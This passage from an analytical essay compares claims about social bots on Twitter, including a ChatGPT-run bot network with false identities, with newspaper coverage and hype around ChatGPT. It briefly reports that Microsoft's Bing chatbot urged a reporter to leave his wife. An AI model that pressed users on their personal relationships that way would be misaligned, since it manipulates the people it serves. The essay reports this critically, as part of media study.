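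The network clearly meets two of Gallwitz's three conditions, automatic interaction and a false identity. The third is disputable because the operators apparently cared more about attracting visitors to their websites than about changing anyone's politics. In 2020 Gallwitz had already acknowledged that Twitter had many commercial spam accounts, some of them probably highly automated and some involved in cryptocurrency fraud. A defender of Gallwitz could put the network in that category, but this defence is weak because an operator can make the same program argue about migration by changing its instructions. The subtitle of his 2019 article with Kreil claimed there was no evidence that social bots even existed, which was defensible at the time but no longer is.

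The study also undermines his method of recognising human accounts. He had written that irony, an understanding of other users' remarks and sensible comments on current events, taken together, were mostly far beyond what a program could produce. That was a sound test for the accounts he examined in 2019, but since ChatGPT it proves very little. A researcher who read 109 accounts today and judged them all human could be much less sure of the result. Yang and Menczer could find only operators who had made a mistake, so their study doesn't show how many more careful ones there are.

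The real bots built in 2023 do not make the earlier counts correct, because those counts included real people, such as a paediatrician whom Botometer flagged in 2019. Another of Gallwitz's arguments has also held up better. He pointed out that automated posts tend to be dull and that dull accounts lose followers, so automation alone does not bring influence. One doctor in the vaccine sample had used a commercial service to automate his tweets for a year and gained 11 followers. Language models can write livelier posts than that service, but the accounts in the ChatGPT network mostly interacted with each other.

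### How newspapers covered ChatGPT

After ChatGPT appeared, Gallwitz contributed to a set of comments on "Risiken aktueller KI-Forschung" ("risks of current AI research"), according to his Science Media Center profile. Another contributor's profile, Science Media Center Germany's *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*, dates the set to 3 April 2023 and includes language models among its topics. Neither profile includes the comments.

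In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined the websites of six chatbot companies, public remarks by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 articles in *The New York Times* from November 2022 to August 2024, and described how all three groups contributed to the hype around ChatGPT. OpenAI invited users to ask ChatGPT anything, as if it were a reference work, although it often got facts wrong. Elon Musk called it "scary good", and Bill Gates announced a new age. The newspaper published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and it described the competition between companies as an arms race. Bareis found that the newspaper promoted the idea of a race more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

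In Bareis's account, the last stage was the open letters of 2023 that warned of loss of control and human extinction. Bareis argues that they drew attention away from present problems, such as the concentration of data and models in a few companies. Even if they did, the warnings could still have been correct and sincere, and some signatories were academics who weren't selling chatbots.

The study is an interpretation of selected texts and gives no figure for how many of the 86 articles were sensational or sober, so it shows well how the exaggeration worked but not how common it was. Bareis also takes the text-generator argument for granted and considers it unsurprising that language models struggle with logic. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 have made that part of the article outdated.

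Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) studied German coverage more systematically. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, they used a partly automated analysis to find out who got to speak in ten newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. They found scientists and entrepreneurs almost equally represented, although earlier research had suggested that business people dominate reporting on AI. But practical experience of developing AI, often tied to companies, was more common among the speakers than independent knowledge of how the technology works. The researchers counted speakers and did not check whether the articles were accurate.

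Their finding points to a real shortage, but more scientists would not have prevented the reports on social bots. Many of the numbers in those reports came from university researchers and had passed peer review. The reporters needed somebody to ask for the list of accounts and look at a few of them.

The comparison between the two stories also fails because the public could test ChatGPT for themselves. A newspaper reader in 2018 could not check whether 28 percent of certain tweets came from bots, and for years nobody could show Gallwitz a single example of such a bot. ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day and had 100 million users by February 2023. Anyone who doubted an article about it could type in a question and read the answer, so a critic who dismissed its fluency as a rumour, like the bot armies, would have been proved wrong within minutes.

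Testing a chatbot directly also has limits. One strange conversation with Bing shows that such conversations can happen, but not how often they do, and a chatbot that answers a question well once may not do so again. Nor does a test show how many jobs a chatbot will replace or what a company's next model will be able to do. For such claims, readers depend on figures collected by others, as they did with claims about social bots.
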